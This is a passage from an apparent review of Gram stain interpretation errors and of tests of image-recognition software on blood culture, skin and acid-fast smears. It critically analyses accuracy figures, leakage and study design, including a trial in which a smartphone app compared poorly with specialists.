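| *Fusobacterium* | 10 | 1 |
| *Capnocytophaga* | 6 | 2 |
| *Campylobacter* | 4 | 0 |
| All others | 38 | 13 |
| Total | 76 | 61 |

*Candida albicans* was much easier to miss than most organisms. The Wayson stain found it in four cultures, about 2% of that year's *C. albicans* cultures, which implies a total of around 200. The Gram stain had missed 31, or roughly 15%. Uehara and colleagues found that every report of yeast matched the later culture, so the difficulty seems to be seeing the yeast at all. Attaway's team does not explain why both stains failed, but notes that laboratories using acridine orange, a fluorescent stain, have reported finding more fungi.

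The second stain helped most with thin, pale Gram-negative bacteria. The red counterstain colours them weakly, and the background takes up the same dye. A reader had dismissed one *Fusobacterium* as debris. Poor contrast cannot explain why readers missed the staphylococci, which stain dark purple. Attaway and colleagues suspect that a second look of any kind would have found those, and that when organisms are sparse, the amount of smear examined may matter more than the dye. Software could help because it can examine far more of a slide than a person has time for. But a program that averages its scores over hundreds of regions could still miss bacteria that appear in only a few.

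Missing an organism on the slide can also make the culture more likely to fail. *Campylobacter* needs low oxygen, which laboratories do not routinely provide when they plate broth in which the reader saw no organisms. A reader who notices the curved, gull-wing shapes knows to culture the sample in low oxygen.

### Gram-negative bacteria that stayed purple

*Misinterpretation of Gram Stain from the Stationary Growth Phase* (Bazzi, Al-Tawfiq and Rabaan, 2017) describes two patients at a hospital in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The first was a 12-year-old boy with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea who had been around animals in the desert. Doctors took blood for culture and sent him home. Four days later, all three of his aerobic blood culture bottles showed growth. The laboratory reported Gram-positive rods and suspected coryneforms, skin bacteria that usually get into a bottle by contamination.

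The boy had *Brucella*, a Gram-negative bacterium that people catch from livestock. Its cells had stained purple and varied from round to rod-shaped, as coryneforms do. The culture at first seemed to confirm the mistake, because *Brucella* and coryneforms both grow slowly. Staff kept investigating because a contaminant was unlikely to turn up in all three bottles. An automated identification system failed to identify the organism after 18 hours. Two simple chemical tests then pointed to *Brucella*, and PCR confirmed it more than two and a half days after the bottles had signalled growth.

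The boy had already returned to hospital because of the positive culture, and he recovered there on antibiotics. The laboratory's staff were also at risk, since *Brucella* infection is one of the more common infections people catch from handling cultures.

The second patient was a 79-year-old man on a ventilator. A technician saw giant purple oval cocci, which suggested staphylococci, but the preliminary report to the ward said "Gram-positive bacilli". Eighteen hours later, colonies on the plates suggested Gram-negative rods. The organism was multidrug-resistant *Acinetobacter*, and the man recovered on colistin. Bazzi and colleagues do not say whether the wrong report changed his treatment in the meantime.

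*Acinetobacter* keeps the purple dye that alcohol should wash out, so even a properly made slide can show the wrong colour. The bacteria are short rods while they multiply but become rounder once growth levels off, which may happen before someone stains the broth. When the laboratory stained fresh smears from the bottles and plates, it saw Gram-negative rods and giant purple ovals. Nothing grew on agar meant for Gram-positive bacteria, which suggests that the ovals were also *Acinetobacter*.

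A second person reading the first slide would have seen the same purple cells, and a classifier would have been given an image of them. Bazzi and colleagues recommend making a new slide from the plate after four to six hours, when the growth is young. A classifier might learn to treat giant purple ovals as a warning sign, but only if its developers had enough such slides and labelled them from culture results, since labels that technicians assigned by eye would train it to repeat their mistake.

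### Rods that looked like a fungus

*Defining the value of medical microbiology consultation* (Rodino, Luethy and colleagues, 2024), a survey of seven US medical centres, reports a case in which a junior technologist saw what looked like fungal threads in a positive blood culture and telephoned the doctor. The doctor said that another hospital had already found Gram-negative rods in this patient. The technologist asked for help, and senior colleagues recognised unusually long rods. A rapid test identified *Salmonella*. The consultation took less than an hour and spared the patient a possible course of antifungal drugs.

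The colleagues thought an antibiotic might have altered the rods. Some antibiotics stop a bacterium from building the wall that divides it in two, so it grows into a thread. Treated patients are therefore more likely to have misleading slides, and many patients have already had antibiotics when their blood is drawn.

McMahon's program, which has no class for fungi, might have correctly classified the threads as Gram-negative rods, or wrongly as Gram-positive rods if the staining was poor. The technologist's error was discovered because the doctor knew the patient's history. A program that processes only the image can't check its result against that history, and releasing results automatically would remove the conversation in which a person might do so. The laboratory's director later told staff to consult a senior colleague whenever they suspect fungus in a sample from a normally sterile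 part of the body.

### A correct result that doctors dismissed

A patient can come to harm even when the laboratory's result is correct. *Contaminated or Not?* (Weinstein, 2008) describes a 62-year-old man with an implanted defibrillator whose two blood cultures grew *Corynebacterium*. Doctors admitted him and started antibiotics. When scans and repeat cultures showed nothing, they concluded that the bacteria had come from his skin and sent him home. A month later he returned to the emergency department, and two more cultures grew *Corynebacterium*. A covering doctor who did not know him assumed contamination and did nothing. Three weeks later, his defibrillator gave him a shock. He had an infected heart valve and recovered fully on vancomycin.

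Weinstein puts the probability that the second pair of cultures was contaminated at less than 1 in 1,000. If 3% of cultures are contaminated, the chance of two together is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But that is how often two cultures from an uninfected patient would both be contaminated. The probability that a patient with two positive cultures is uninfected also depends on how common the infection is. If 1 in 1,000 patients tested had it, and cultures always detected it, only about half of patients with two positive cultures would be infected. This man had a device that bacteria can colonise and an earlier pair of positive cultures, so his probability of infection was surely much higher, and Weinstein's criticism of the covering doctor stands.

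The slide alone could not have shown whether the infection was real. In the 1990s data that Weinstein reproduces, 178 of 204 *S. aureus* isolates were true pathogens, compared with 87 of 703 isolates of other staphylococci. Both appear as Gram-positive cocci in clusters, so even a correct report of clusters would have meant a real infection only 29% of the time, and better image reading would not change that.

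### Whether a slow reading kills patients

Software may also save time, which one study suggests could save lives. *Decreased Mortality Associated With Prompt Gram Staining of Blood Cultures* (Barenfanger, Graham and colleagues, 2008) compared 99 patients whose slides the laboratory processed within an hour with 99 matched patients whose slides took longer. The average times were 0.1 and 3.3 hours. Ten patients (10.1%) died in the prompt group and 19 (19.2%) in the slow group. With one fewer death in the slow group, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

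These are crude death rates, not adjusted for how ill the patients were. The bottles in each pair had taken almost the same time to signal, a rough guide to the number of bacteria in the blood. But matching balances only the characteristics researchers choose to match. Slides may be late when the wards are also short of staff, and patients could then die more often for reasons unrelated to the slide.

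The effect also looks too large for a three-hour delay. Suppose 40% of the patients, the top of the range given earlier for septic patients, were on an ineffective drug when the bottle signalled. If only those patients could benefit from a faster result, the delay would have to kill nearly one in four of them to produce a nine-point difference. That is about three times the gap in deaths that Ohnuma and colleagues found between effective and ineffective early treatment of bacterial infections. Prompt slides probably do help some patients, but this study doesn't reliably show how many.

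Much of the delay comes from steps other than reading the slide. In the survey by Schifman and colleagues, laboratories that processed blood cultures continuously took a median of 37 minutes from the bottle's signal to notifying someone of the result, while those that processed them intermittently took 124 minutes. Preparing the slide was the longest step.

### Which errors software would share

People's error rates do not carry over to software, because the causes differ. A program does not tire or stop looking after finding the first organism, but it can fail on a blurred field that a person would refocus. People and software are more likely to share errors that begin in the stain. For example, many blood culture bottles contain resin or charcoal particles that soak up antibiotics. These particles also hold the purple dye, so both people and software can mistake them for Gram-positive bacteria.

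Having a person check the software is less protective when both misread the same slides. If the person and the software each misread 1% of slides and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 slide in 10,000. If half of each one's errors come from the same misleading slides, both will be wrong on about 1 in 200. Case reports cannot be used to measure this overlap, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases and rarely know how many similar slides people read correctly. Measuring it requires running the software on slides that people have also read and checking both readings against culture results.

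## Tests of software on stored slides and images

In a study by McMahon and colleagues, a program misclassified about 68 of 475 slides (about 14%), while technologists at their hospital had initially misreported 11. The program classified 8 of those 11 correctly and got the other three wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the technologists', it would be expected to misclassify one or two of the 11. Three is too close to that to show whether the program and the technologists tend to get the same slides wrong.

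Most tests of these programs use stored slides. Researchers scan slides that a laboratory has finished with, label each one with what grew in culture, train the program on some and test it on the others. The method is cheap, and it can't harm patients because no doctor acts on the program's answers. But the researchers decide which slides to include, how to divide the images and what counts as one answer, and each choice can make a program look better than it would in a working laboratory.

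### From crops to whole blood slides

*Automated Interpretation of Blood Culture Gram Stains* (Smith, Kang and Kirby, 2018) describes one of the earliest tests. The team made 100,213 small crops from 25,488 microscope images. Each crop showed cocci in clusters, cocci in pairs or chains, Gram-negative rods, or background. A convolutional network classified 94.9% of the test crops correctly. The team then ran it without human help on new images from 189 whole slides. McMahon and colleagues give its accuracy on those slides as 92.5%, but note that this figure excludes slides that the program wrongly called background, which are false negatives.

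The program did slightly worse on slides than on individual crops, although combining many crops should have made it more accurate. If it misclassified 5% of crops and the errors were independent, a majority vote of just nine crops would be wrong for about one slide in 30,000. One likely reason is that errors cluster, because a badly stained slide produces many misleading crops. Another is that crops selected by a program are harder to classify than crops prepared by people.

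The program was weakest on chains, although the study's abstract suggests the opposite. It gives a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 75.0% for chains. Specificity is the share of samples outside a class that a test correctly excludes, so 75% would mean that the program misclassified a quarter of the other slides as chains. But the abstract's figures also show that it classified at least 93% of clusters and 96% of rods correctly. The figures are consistent only if the sensitivity and specificity columns are swapped. Gonzalez (2026) reads them that way in *Seeing clearly without your lenses*, giving 75% as the share of chains that the program identified. A news report, Chief Healthcare Executive's *Beth Israel Researchers Use AI to Spot Bacteria in the Bloodstream*, used the figures as printed and described chains as the program's greatest success.

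Walter, Weissert and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, reported in *Performance evaluation of machine-assisted interpretation of Gram stains from positive blood cultures*. They scanned 1,555 slides and used seven classes, including yeasts, mixed infections and slides with no organisms. Medical staff reviewed the program's classifications before the team compared them with ordinary microscopy, so the results describe the software and staff together. The reviewed classifications matched microscopy for 97.4% of rods, 95.8% of clusters, 87.6% of pairs and chains, 87.0% of slides with no organisms and 83.3% of yeasts. Results were similar when the team used mass spectrometry as the reference standard.

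Even with human review, the assisted reading differed from microscopy on one yeast slide in six. The figure for rods is also less impressive than it looks, because the program put Gram-positive and Gram-negative rods in a single class. A doctor could not tell from its output alone whether the patient needed a drug for Gram-negative bacteria. Walter's team concluded that the software was "not yet ready for clinical implementation". A conference abstract by Walter and colleagues lists four of the nine authors in Altlussheim, the German town where the scanner manufacturer MetaSystems is based, so they may have worked for the company.

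### Accuracy by class

McMahon's vision transformer worked without human review and got 85.7% of slides right. That average covers five very different results.

| Class | Slides | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-positive cocci in clusters | 184 | 94.5% | 87.1% |
| Gram-negative rods | 122 | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| Gram-positive cocci in pairs or chains | 68 | 69.2% | 88.8% |
| No bacteria | 64 | 84.3% | 81.6% |
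| Gram-positive rods | 37 | 54.0% | 55.5% |

The program missed nearly half of the Gram-positive rods. Accuracy does not reflect this well because clusters and Gram-negative rods make up almost two thirds of the slides. The average of the five sensitivities, which gives each class equal weight, is 79%. McMahon's team tried to compensate for the shortage of slides from rare classes by repeating them up to 11 times in each round of training, but repetition does not add new examples, and the team expects to need many more slides.

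People also find Gram-positive rods difficult, but in the College of American Pathologists survey they got only 6% of those cultures wrong.

About 13% of the test slides had no bacteria, and 18% of the program's "none" labels were wrong. In the earlier example, where 200 of 10,000 bottles had no bacteria, the program would correctly label about 169 of those 200 "none". It would also label 3% of the other 9,800 bottles (294) "none", so about 64% of its "none" labels would be wrong.

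McMahon and colleagues also tested the program on 27 slides from a second hospital, Stanford, where it only had to distinguish Gram-positive from Gram-negative. It classified 25 correctly (92.6%), a higher rate than at the first hospital, but the task was easier and the sample was small. The published 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is 88.5% to 96.0%. A standard calculation for 25 correct out of 27 gives a wider interval, about 76% to 99%.

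An older design, a convolutional network trained on the same Dartmouth slides, got 77% right on the five-class task at Dartmouth. On the simpler colour task, it got 70% of the Stanford slides right and 53% of 1,000 small images from Mannheim in Germany, where guessing would get about 50%. The vision transformer got 90% of the Mannheim images right. The two programs were nine points apart on the five-class task at Dartmouth but 37 points apart on the colour task with the Mannheim images, so a test on slides from one hospital is a poor guide to how much two programs may differ elsewhere.

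Speed also matters because the result is urgent. The Dartmouth system took 16 minutes per slide, including 10 for scanning. McMahon's team suggests processing slides in overnight batches to save time, but says this would be too slow for positive blood cultures.

### Rejected slides

In their 2026 test of the lensless scanner, Smith and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.3% (60 of the 65 slides in the earlier matrix). The next table also includes the 12 slides that the program's quality check rejected.

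| Outcome | Slides | Share of all 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 78% |
| Right colour, wrong arrangement | 2 | 3% |
| Wrong colour | 3 | 4% |
| No answer | 12 | 16% |

The software gives the right answer on 78% of slides, a share called the yield. A laboratory can use the yield to estimate how much reading the software would take over, but a doctor deciding how far to trust a result needs the accuracy among answered slides. If nobody is on duty at night, a slide the software rejects still waits until morning.

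Leaving rejected slides out of the accuracy calculation can also hide a weakness in one class. The program correctly classified 6 of the 8 chain slides it did not reject. If two of the 12 rejected slides also showed chains, it correctly classified only 6 of 10.

The result of 6 out of 8 is also an imprecise estimate of the true sensitivity for chains. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 97%, so the program could miss almost two-thirds of chain slides or very few. Estimating a sensitivity of about 75% to within five percentage points would take roughly 290 chain slides. Chains made up one in eight of the classified slides, so researchers collecting slides as they arrive would need about 2,300 in total. The interval for overall accuracy is narrower, from 83% to about 97%, because it uses all 65 slides.

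### Errors that cross the Gram boundary

The program classified 62 of 65 slides correctly using colour alone. It was right on 14 of 15 Gram-negative slides and 48 of 50 Gram-positive slides. A developer could report this as 95% accuracy.

In one of the three colour errors, the program labelled Gram-negative rods as Gram-positive cocci in clusters, which is four times as bad as the reverse under the invented weights used earlier. In the other two, it labelled Gram-positive cocci as Gram-negative rods. The doctor might then add a drug the patient doesn't need, which is usually less dangerous unless the doctor also stops the drug that was working. The remaining two errors, between clusters and chains, leave the colour right but can still mislead a doctor judging whether the bacteria are skin contaminants.

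The test was too small to measure how often the most dangerous of these errors occurs. One such error in 15 Gram-negative slides is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%.

Poor images are probably not the main cause of the mistakes. Smith and colleagues asked six laboratory scientists, none of whom had read Gram stains from digital images before, to classify 16 slides from the scanner's pictures. Of their 96 readings, 87 were right, one was wrong and eight were "indeterminate". The scientists were therefore right in 99% of the readings where they gave a definite answer, and in 91% of all readings. The pictures evidently contain enough information for an experienced scientist, although the scientists and the program did not classify the same slides. The slides that people could not classify had passed the quality check but tended to have very few organisms.

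### Thousands of images from a few slides

The most impressive result among the recent blood studies comes from *Using deep learning methods to automatically interpret blood culture Gram stains* (Yiş, Kocadurdu and Berktaş, 2025), in which the best of four networks scored 99% on 45,700 test images. Those images came from only 70 slides, and all 8,300 images of cocci in clusters came from six slides.

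Images from one slide share its staining, its thickness and usually its species, so a program tends to get many of them right or wrong together. A standard formula estimates how many independent images they are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ),

where *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number per slide, and ρ is the correlation between results for images from the same slide. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Here *m* is about 653. If ρ is 0.1, the 45,700 images are worth about 690 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, they are worth about 140. Yiş and colleagues do not report a correlation, so these are illustrations. For clusters, the safest count is six. Even if the program had classified all six slides correctly, its true sensitivity on new slides could be as low as 54%.

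A more serious problem, called leakage, arises when images from one slide are in both the training set and the test set. Each slide has its own shade of dye, background and flaws, and a network can learn to associate these with the slide's label. It then scores well on test images from that slide but badly on a new patient's slide. The same can happen on a smaller scale when the two sets contain different slides from one bottle, or slides from different bottles from one patient.

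Yiş's team used different slides for training and testing, but they made at least two smears from each positive bottle and do not say whether they kept smears from the same bottle in the same set. Smith and colleagues also tested on slides they had not used in training, but their collection included repeat cultures from the same patients. If one culture from a patient was in the training set and another was in the test set, the program could have been tested on a strain of bacteria that was also in its training data.

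In *AI-Driven Rapid Identification of Bacterial and Fungal Pathogens in Blood Smears*, Sroka-Oleksiak, Pardyl and colleagues (2025) divided 16,637 images from 286 patients in Kraków so that each patient's images were in only one set. Two of the team are affiliated with the company Ardigen, and a patent application covers part of the work. They tried to name the species, which is harder than reporting a Gram stain result. One program correctly identified 77% of images across 14 bacterial species and an "other" class, and a separate program correctly identified 71% of yeast images. These figures apply only if bacteria and yeasts have already been told apart.

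Much of the confusion was between species that look alike. When the team limited the choice to four bacteria with different shapes or arrangements, accuracy rose to 95.7%. It fell to 72.3% for four species of staphylococcus, but the program still recognised 93.4% of the *Staphylococcus aureus* images in that group. This could help doctors tell real infections from contaminants, which they cannot do from a report that only describes bacteria in clusters. Laboratories would still need to know how often the program mistakes the other three species for *S. aureus*, and whether it can combine about 58 images per patient into one reliable answer.

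*Candida albicans* had the worst result, at 42%, even though microbiologists consider it distinctive. The program first outlines individual cells, a step that works best on round ones, but *C. albicans* can grow either as round cells or as long branching threads.

### Slides that never enter the test

Researchers often choose slides after they know what grew in culture. Smith and colleagues, for example, included only slides from bottles that grew a single organism of one of three common types. A laboratory can't select new slides this way because it reads them before the culture result is available.

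McMahon's team started with 516 scanned slides and removed 26 for showing rare types or mixtures and 15 for poor focus, staining or scanning. The program classified about 407 of the remaining 475 correctly, which is the published 86%, but only 79% of the original 516. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how much of the laboratory's reading the program could do, although it includes slides that a good quality check would have sent to a person.

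Missing classes also reduce the precision of the classes that remain. Yeasts are round or oval and stain purple, so a program with no yeast class might well label them "clusters". In the Dartmouth test, 87% of "clusters" labels were correct. If yeasts made up 7.1% of slides, as fungi did in Pavia, and the program labeled all of them "clusters", that figure would drop to about 74%.

Mixed infections are difficult even for software that has a class for them. In *Accuracy of classification of urinary Gram-stain findings by a computer-aided diagnosis app*, a Japanese comparison on urine slides, the software did worse than specialists on mixed infections. A test without mixed slides therefore misses some of the most likely errors by both people and software.

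The choice of "negative" slides can also make a test easier. Yiş and colleagues took theirs from bottles that the instrument had never flagged, which laboratories do not normally stain. The negative slides that laboratories do have to read come from bottles that the instrument flagged by mistake. Some of these slides are crowded with white cells, which makes them harder to identify as negative.

Selection can also happen at the microscope. The Kraków team used images taken through a 100× oil lens and excluded any that were out of focus, poor in resolution or marred by artefacts. This makes it easier for a program to learn the differences between species. But readers can then infer little from the result about how the program would handle a blurred field, and nothing about whether it could find the right field on a slide.

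*Performances of automated digital imaging of Gram-stained slides with on-screen reading*, a 2021 study from Geneva, tested people reading scanned slides on a screen. The team chose 443 slides without regard to staining quality, number of organisms or species. Of these, 157 came from blood cultures and the rest from the airways and normally sterile parts of the body. Yiş and colleagues cite the study's sensitivity for blood slides as 99.3%. Tests of software could use slides chosen the same way, ideally with specialists reading the same slides, as in *Comparison of Gram stain interpretation accuracy*, a Japanese blood culture trial that failed to show non-inferiority.

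### Fungal threads in skin scrapings

The main recent test on skin samples comes from an Istanbul preprint, *Artefact-Aware Fungal Detection in Dermatophytosis* (Gursoy, Yilmaz and colleagues, February 2026). The team trained a detector to draw a box around each fungal thread or cluster of spores, and to recognise lookalikes, such as fibres and skin debris, as a separate class. They report that it found 97% of the fungal structures in the test images and that 80% of its detections were correct. An image was classified as positive if the detector found at least one structure. By that rule, it identified all 89 positive images (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 3 of 165 negative ones.

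These numbers cannot all be right. The preprint reports one missed structure and nine false detections, which fits the stated percentages only if the test images contained 38 structures in total. But 89 images are counted as positive, which would require at least 89 structures, one in each image.

The journal version, *Artifact-Aware Fungal Detection in Dermatophytosis* (2026), appeared in May and reported more conservative results. The team trained the detector five times on different parts of the data and tested each version on the same 254 images. On average, the detector found 83% of the structures, and 92% of its detections were correct. Sensitivity for whole images averaged 98.9%, with an average of 0.2 positive images missed per run, which implies that the test set had about 18 positive images (0.2 / 1.1%). Even a perfect score on 18 images is compatible with a true sensitivity as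 low as 81%.

The detector can miss one structure in six and still identify almost every positive image, because many images contain several structures and it has to find only one. This helps with heavy infections, but much less when a scraping contains a single faint thread. The miss described in the preprint was a faint or out-of-focus fragment against dense skin debris.

The 2,540 images also came from only 100 specimens and 60 patients, or about 42 images per patient. The team balanced its training groups by image and does not describe keeping each patient's images in one group. If it chose the 254 test images the same way, a patient with 42 images would have about four in the test set and 38 in the development set, and the team would have trained the detector on other images from nearly every patient in the test set.

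All 60 patients had a diagnosis of fungal infection, so the negative images were mostly empty fields from infected people. The study did not test the detector on patients with eczema or psoriasis. Laboratories also have to examine scrapings from these patients, who are the ones a false positive would harm.

A low error rate per image can also become a high one per patient. The preprint's 3 false alarms in 165 negative images amount to 1.8%. The study has about 25 images per specimen. If a laboratory called a specimen positive whenever any image was positive, and false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a clean specimen would be

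1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁵ ≈ 37%.

False alarms probably cluster, because a scraping full of fibres would produce several at once. Clustering would lower the share of patients affected, but 1.8% would still be much too low an estimate for a whole specimen. A laboratory could require two or three detections before it reports a fungus, but it would then miss some light infections.

The journal version also tested two convolutional detectors on the same images. All three detectors had similar sensitivity, finding between 80% and 84% of the fungal structures, but they differed greatly in how often their detections were wrong. About two thirds of the detections made by Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the three, were false.

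### Few organisms and a lot of debris

Bacteria multiply in the broth of a blood culture bottle for hours before an instrument flags the bottle as positive. Walter and colleagues found that their system could detect organisms at 100,000 per millilitre, and they expected any positive bottle to contain at least that many. The broth also spreads the bacteria evenly, so a region picked at random from a slide labelled "Gram-negative rods" probably contains some. One label per slide was therefore enough to train McMahon's program.

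Skin, wound and sputum samples go onto the slide without this growth step. A positive slide may have organisms in only a few places, so a region picked at random probably contains none. If every region were given the slide's label, the program would learn to identify skin cells or mucus as bacteria, so people have to mark the organisms by hand. The trained program must then search a large area that is nearly all debris.

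English, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a convolutional neural network for direct detection of acid-fast bacilli*, describe how hard it was to detect these bacteria with software at ARUP Laboratories, a US reference laboratory that wanted the software for its own use. Acid-fast bacilli, which include the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and leprosy, are 0.2 to 0.5 micrometres wide, or about one or two pixels in the team's images. Finding even one on a slide can affect the diagnosis. The team concluded that the program needs to improve before it is clinically useful in their laboratory.

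Staff marked 11,411 bacilli by hand, but 88% of them came from five heavily infected slides, including 7,197 from a single slide. Very few examples came from lightly infected slides, which are the ones technicians most need help with.

Empty areas caused the opposite problem. The team cut each scan into tiles 74 micrometres across and expected more than 100 empty tiles, and possibly more than 1,000, for each tile with a bacillus. When they trained the program on such a mixture, it usually stopped reporting bacilli altogether, because a negative result was nearly always correct. Training worked better when they reduced the ratio to between 3 and 10 empty tiles for each positive one.

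That solution distorts the program's confidence scores. Suppose the program is trained on 10 empty tiles for every positive one but processes 1,000 for every positive one in use. The correction given earlier divides the odds by 100, so a tile that the program scores at 90% has about an 8% chance of containing a bacillus. English and colleagues counteracted some of the false alarms by running a first version on negative slides and using the tiles in which it wrongly found bacilli to train a second version.

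Even rare false alarms are a problem because the program searches a large area. To classify a slide, it examined 10,000 tiles, about four times the minimum area that US guidelines recommend for a fluorescent smear. One false alarm per 1,000 tiles would produce an average of ten per slide, making a single real bacillus impossible to distinguish by count. The team therefore called a slide positive only if the number of detections per square millimetre exceeded a threshold, but a threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms also misses patients with few bacilli.

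The team kept all scans of a slide in the same set, which avoided one form of leakage. They had scanned some slides on several machines, so images of the same bacilli could otherwise have appeared in both the training and test sets.

There is very little evidence on wounds. Only 17 of the 231 specimens that English and colleagues collected came from wounds, and one of those grew acid-fast bacteria. The 27 Stanford slides in McMahon's study included some wound samples, but the program only had to report the colour of the bacteria. Neither study shows whether software can recognise the ordinary bacteria in a wound swab, separate them from harmless skin bacteria, or detect more than one kind. Gonzalez calls for tests on samples taken directly from patients, which vary more than broth and often contain fewer organisms.

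None of these studies tested software on leprosy smears. The ARUP slides are the closest match because the bacilli hold a similar red dye, but the samples grew tuberculosis bacteria and related species. A leprosy laboratory must also grade the number of bacilli on the bacteriological index. The ARUP program estimates density, but its developers used the estimate only to separate positive slides from negative ones. Adapting the program would require hand-marked smears at every level of the index, and biopsies or PCR to check the negative smears.

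## Software compared with specialists on the same images

Testing software against culture results does not show how well a person would read the same image. Two Japanese trials gave specialists and a smartphone app the same photographs of Gram-stained slides. The app did much worse than the specialists on blood cultures and slightly better on urine samples.

### The blood culture trial

*Comparison of Gram stain interpretation accuracy* (2026), by Furui Ebisawa, Ohji and colleagues, compared an app with twenty specialists (nine doctors and eleven technicians). The slides came from blood culture bottles that turned positive over four months at Kobe University Hospital and the National Center for Global Health and Medicine in Tokyo. Staff photographed one microscope field at a time with an iPhone clamped to the eyepiece. Each specialist read the other hospital's photographs on a computer screen.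 CarbGeM, which makes the app and employs some of the researchers, ran the app on the images. Neither the specialists nor the app had the culture results.

The trial gave every species equal weight, however rare. The team sorted organisms from aerobic bottles (those containing air) into 19 groups and added "no bacteria" and "mixed", making 21 categories. Each of the two hospitals supplied three slides per category and three photographs per slide, for a total of 378 images. Anaerobic bottles had 15 categories and 270 images. When a hospital had too few patients with a species, staff prepared samples from a reference strain.

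For each image, the readers gave the colour and shape, without saying whether cocci formed clusters or chains. They also gave the species group. To be non-inferior, the app could be at most 5 percentage points worse, so the whole 95% interval for the difference had to lie above −5.

| Task | Bottles | Specialists right | App right | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Aerobic | 91.5% | 75.4% | −16.1 (−20.7 to −11.9) |
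| Colour and shape | Anaerobic | 90.1% | 76.7% | −13.4 (−18.9 to −8.6) |
| Species group | Aerobic | 47.2% | 50.8% | +3.6 (−1.6 to +8.9) |
| Species group | Anaerobic | 47.0% | 41.9% | −5.1 (−11.2 to +1.1) |

The team concluded that it had not demonstrated non-inferiority for colour and shape, but the result is worse than that, because both intervals lie entirely below −5. The published intervals are too narrow because the data include repeated photographs of the same slides, but correcting for this probably would not extend either interval to −5. Even the least accurate specialist got 84.7% of the aerobic images right.

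The app did meet the standard for species in aerobic bottles, mainly because it was good at identifying Gram-positive bacteria. It recognised 78% of the *Staphylococcus aureus* images, compared with 51% for the specialists, and 82% of its *S. aureus* answers were correct, compared with 43% of theirs. It also identified 12 of 18 *Listeria* images, while no specialist answered *Listeria* for any aerobic image. These results come from only six slides per species. Matching the specialists is a low standard, since both they and the app were wrong about half the time.

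### Missed organisms and false "mixed" answers

The next table shows the errors in colour and shape per 100 readings.

| Error | Specialists, aerobic | App, aerobic | Specialists, anaerobic | App, anaerobic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour, with or without wrong shape | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Wrong shape only | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Missed organism | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Organism reported where there is none | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
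| Other, often one organism reported as mixed | 2.2 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| All errors | 8.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

The app confused Gram-positive with Gram-negative bacteria about as rarely as the specialists did. Most of its extra errors were missed organisms and false reports of mixed infection.

In aerobic bottles, the app missed organisms in 28 of 378 readings, five times the specialists' rate of 56 in 3,780. When the app answered "none", it was right in only 11 of 39 readings (28%). The trial's error counts suggest that the specialists' "none" answers were right about 76% of the time. The published table lists 69.9% for the specialists in the "none" row and 75.7% in the row for mixed samples, so those two rows are probably swapped.

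The app identified all 18 mixed images from aerobic bottles, but it also called 43 other images mixed, so 29.5% of its "mixed" answers were right. Mixed samples made up nearly 5% of this test. If they made up 2.2%, as technicians found in Pavia, the same error rates would make only about 16% of "mixed" answers right, and the app would call roughly one bottle in seven mixed. Furui Ebisawa and colleagues point out that more than half of the app's errors on Gram-negative rods were false "mixed" answers, which they consider less serious than a miss. The doctor still learns that the bottle contains bacteria, but not that they are Gram-negative, which would guide the choice of drug.

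All the organisms the app missed were Gram-negative. Of the 37 misses across both kinds of bottle, 12 were *Haemophilus influenzae*, a rod so short that it can look round, and 10 were *Campylobacter*. The app classified more than half of the *Campylobacter* images as empty.

The likely reason is that pink bacteria contrast poorly with a pink background. They differ from it mainly in how deep the pink is, whereas purple bacteria are darker than the background and a different colour. A thin or tiny pink cell holds little dye, so it may stand out less than an ordinary streak in the smear. The specialists tended to miss the same kinds of bacteria, though less often.

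The app missed no yeasts, which technicians using the Gram stain often overlooked in the US laboratory described earlier. However, 8 of the app's 26 "yeast" answers were wrong, and each could lead to unnecessary antifungal treatment.

### Why the pilot study was misleading

The team had expected a close result. In an unpublished pilot study, which left out empty and mixed samples, the app got 95.5% of aerobic images right and the specialists got 97.3%. The team used those figures to work out how many images the trial needed.

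The trial's error counts and precision figures show that when an image contained one type of organism and the reader named a single type, the app was right about 93% of the time and the specialists about 94%, close to the pilot's results. Nearly all of the app's shortfall in the trial came from wrong "none" and "mixed" answers, which the pilot was not designed to test.

An earlier study by the same developers, *Research and Development of Image Recognition AI to Estimate Bacterial Species* (Miyatsuka, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), did include both classes. It reported an expected accuracy of 97% for aerobic bottles and an average sensitivity across seven classes of 90%, compared with 72% in the trial. The trial's unusual class proportions cannot explain this fall, because the average counts each class equally. Harder species within the classes may explain some of it. Leakage between training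 and test data may explain more, since the developers used 80% of their data for training and 20% for testing, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they kept photographs of the same slide together.

### Rare species and single images

Furui Ebisawa and colleagues point out that the equal weighting of species could make the app look worse than it would in ordinary work. For example, the app got none of the 18 images of Gram-negative cocci right, but these bacteria rarely turn up in blood.

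As a rough estimate, if 100 aerobic bottles included 54 with Gram-positive cocci, 30 with Gram-negative rods, 7 with yeasts, 5 with Gram-positive rods, 2 with a mixture and 2 with nothing, the trial's sensitivities imply that the app would get 83% right and the specialists 94%. *Haemophilus* and *Campylobacter* made up a quarter of the trial's images of Gram-negative rods, far more than their usual share. Leaving them out could raise the app's sensitivity for these rods from 64% to at most 84%, and its overall accuracy to 89%. Rare species could therefore explain part of the gap, but the app would still be about 5 points behind.

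The team also notes that specialists normally examine many fields before deciding, whereas the trial showed them a single image. This probably lowered the specialists' accuracy more than the app's. The specialists misread 8.5% of the aerobic images, compared with about 1% of blood slides in routine work. The app might improve if it combined several fields, but many of the organisms it missed were in repeated photographs of the same slide, so more photographs would not always help.

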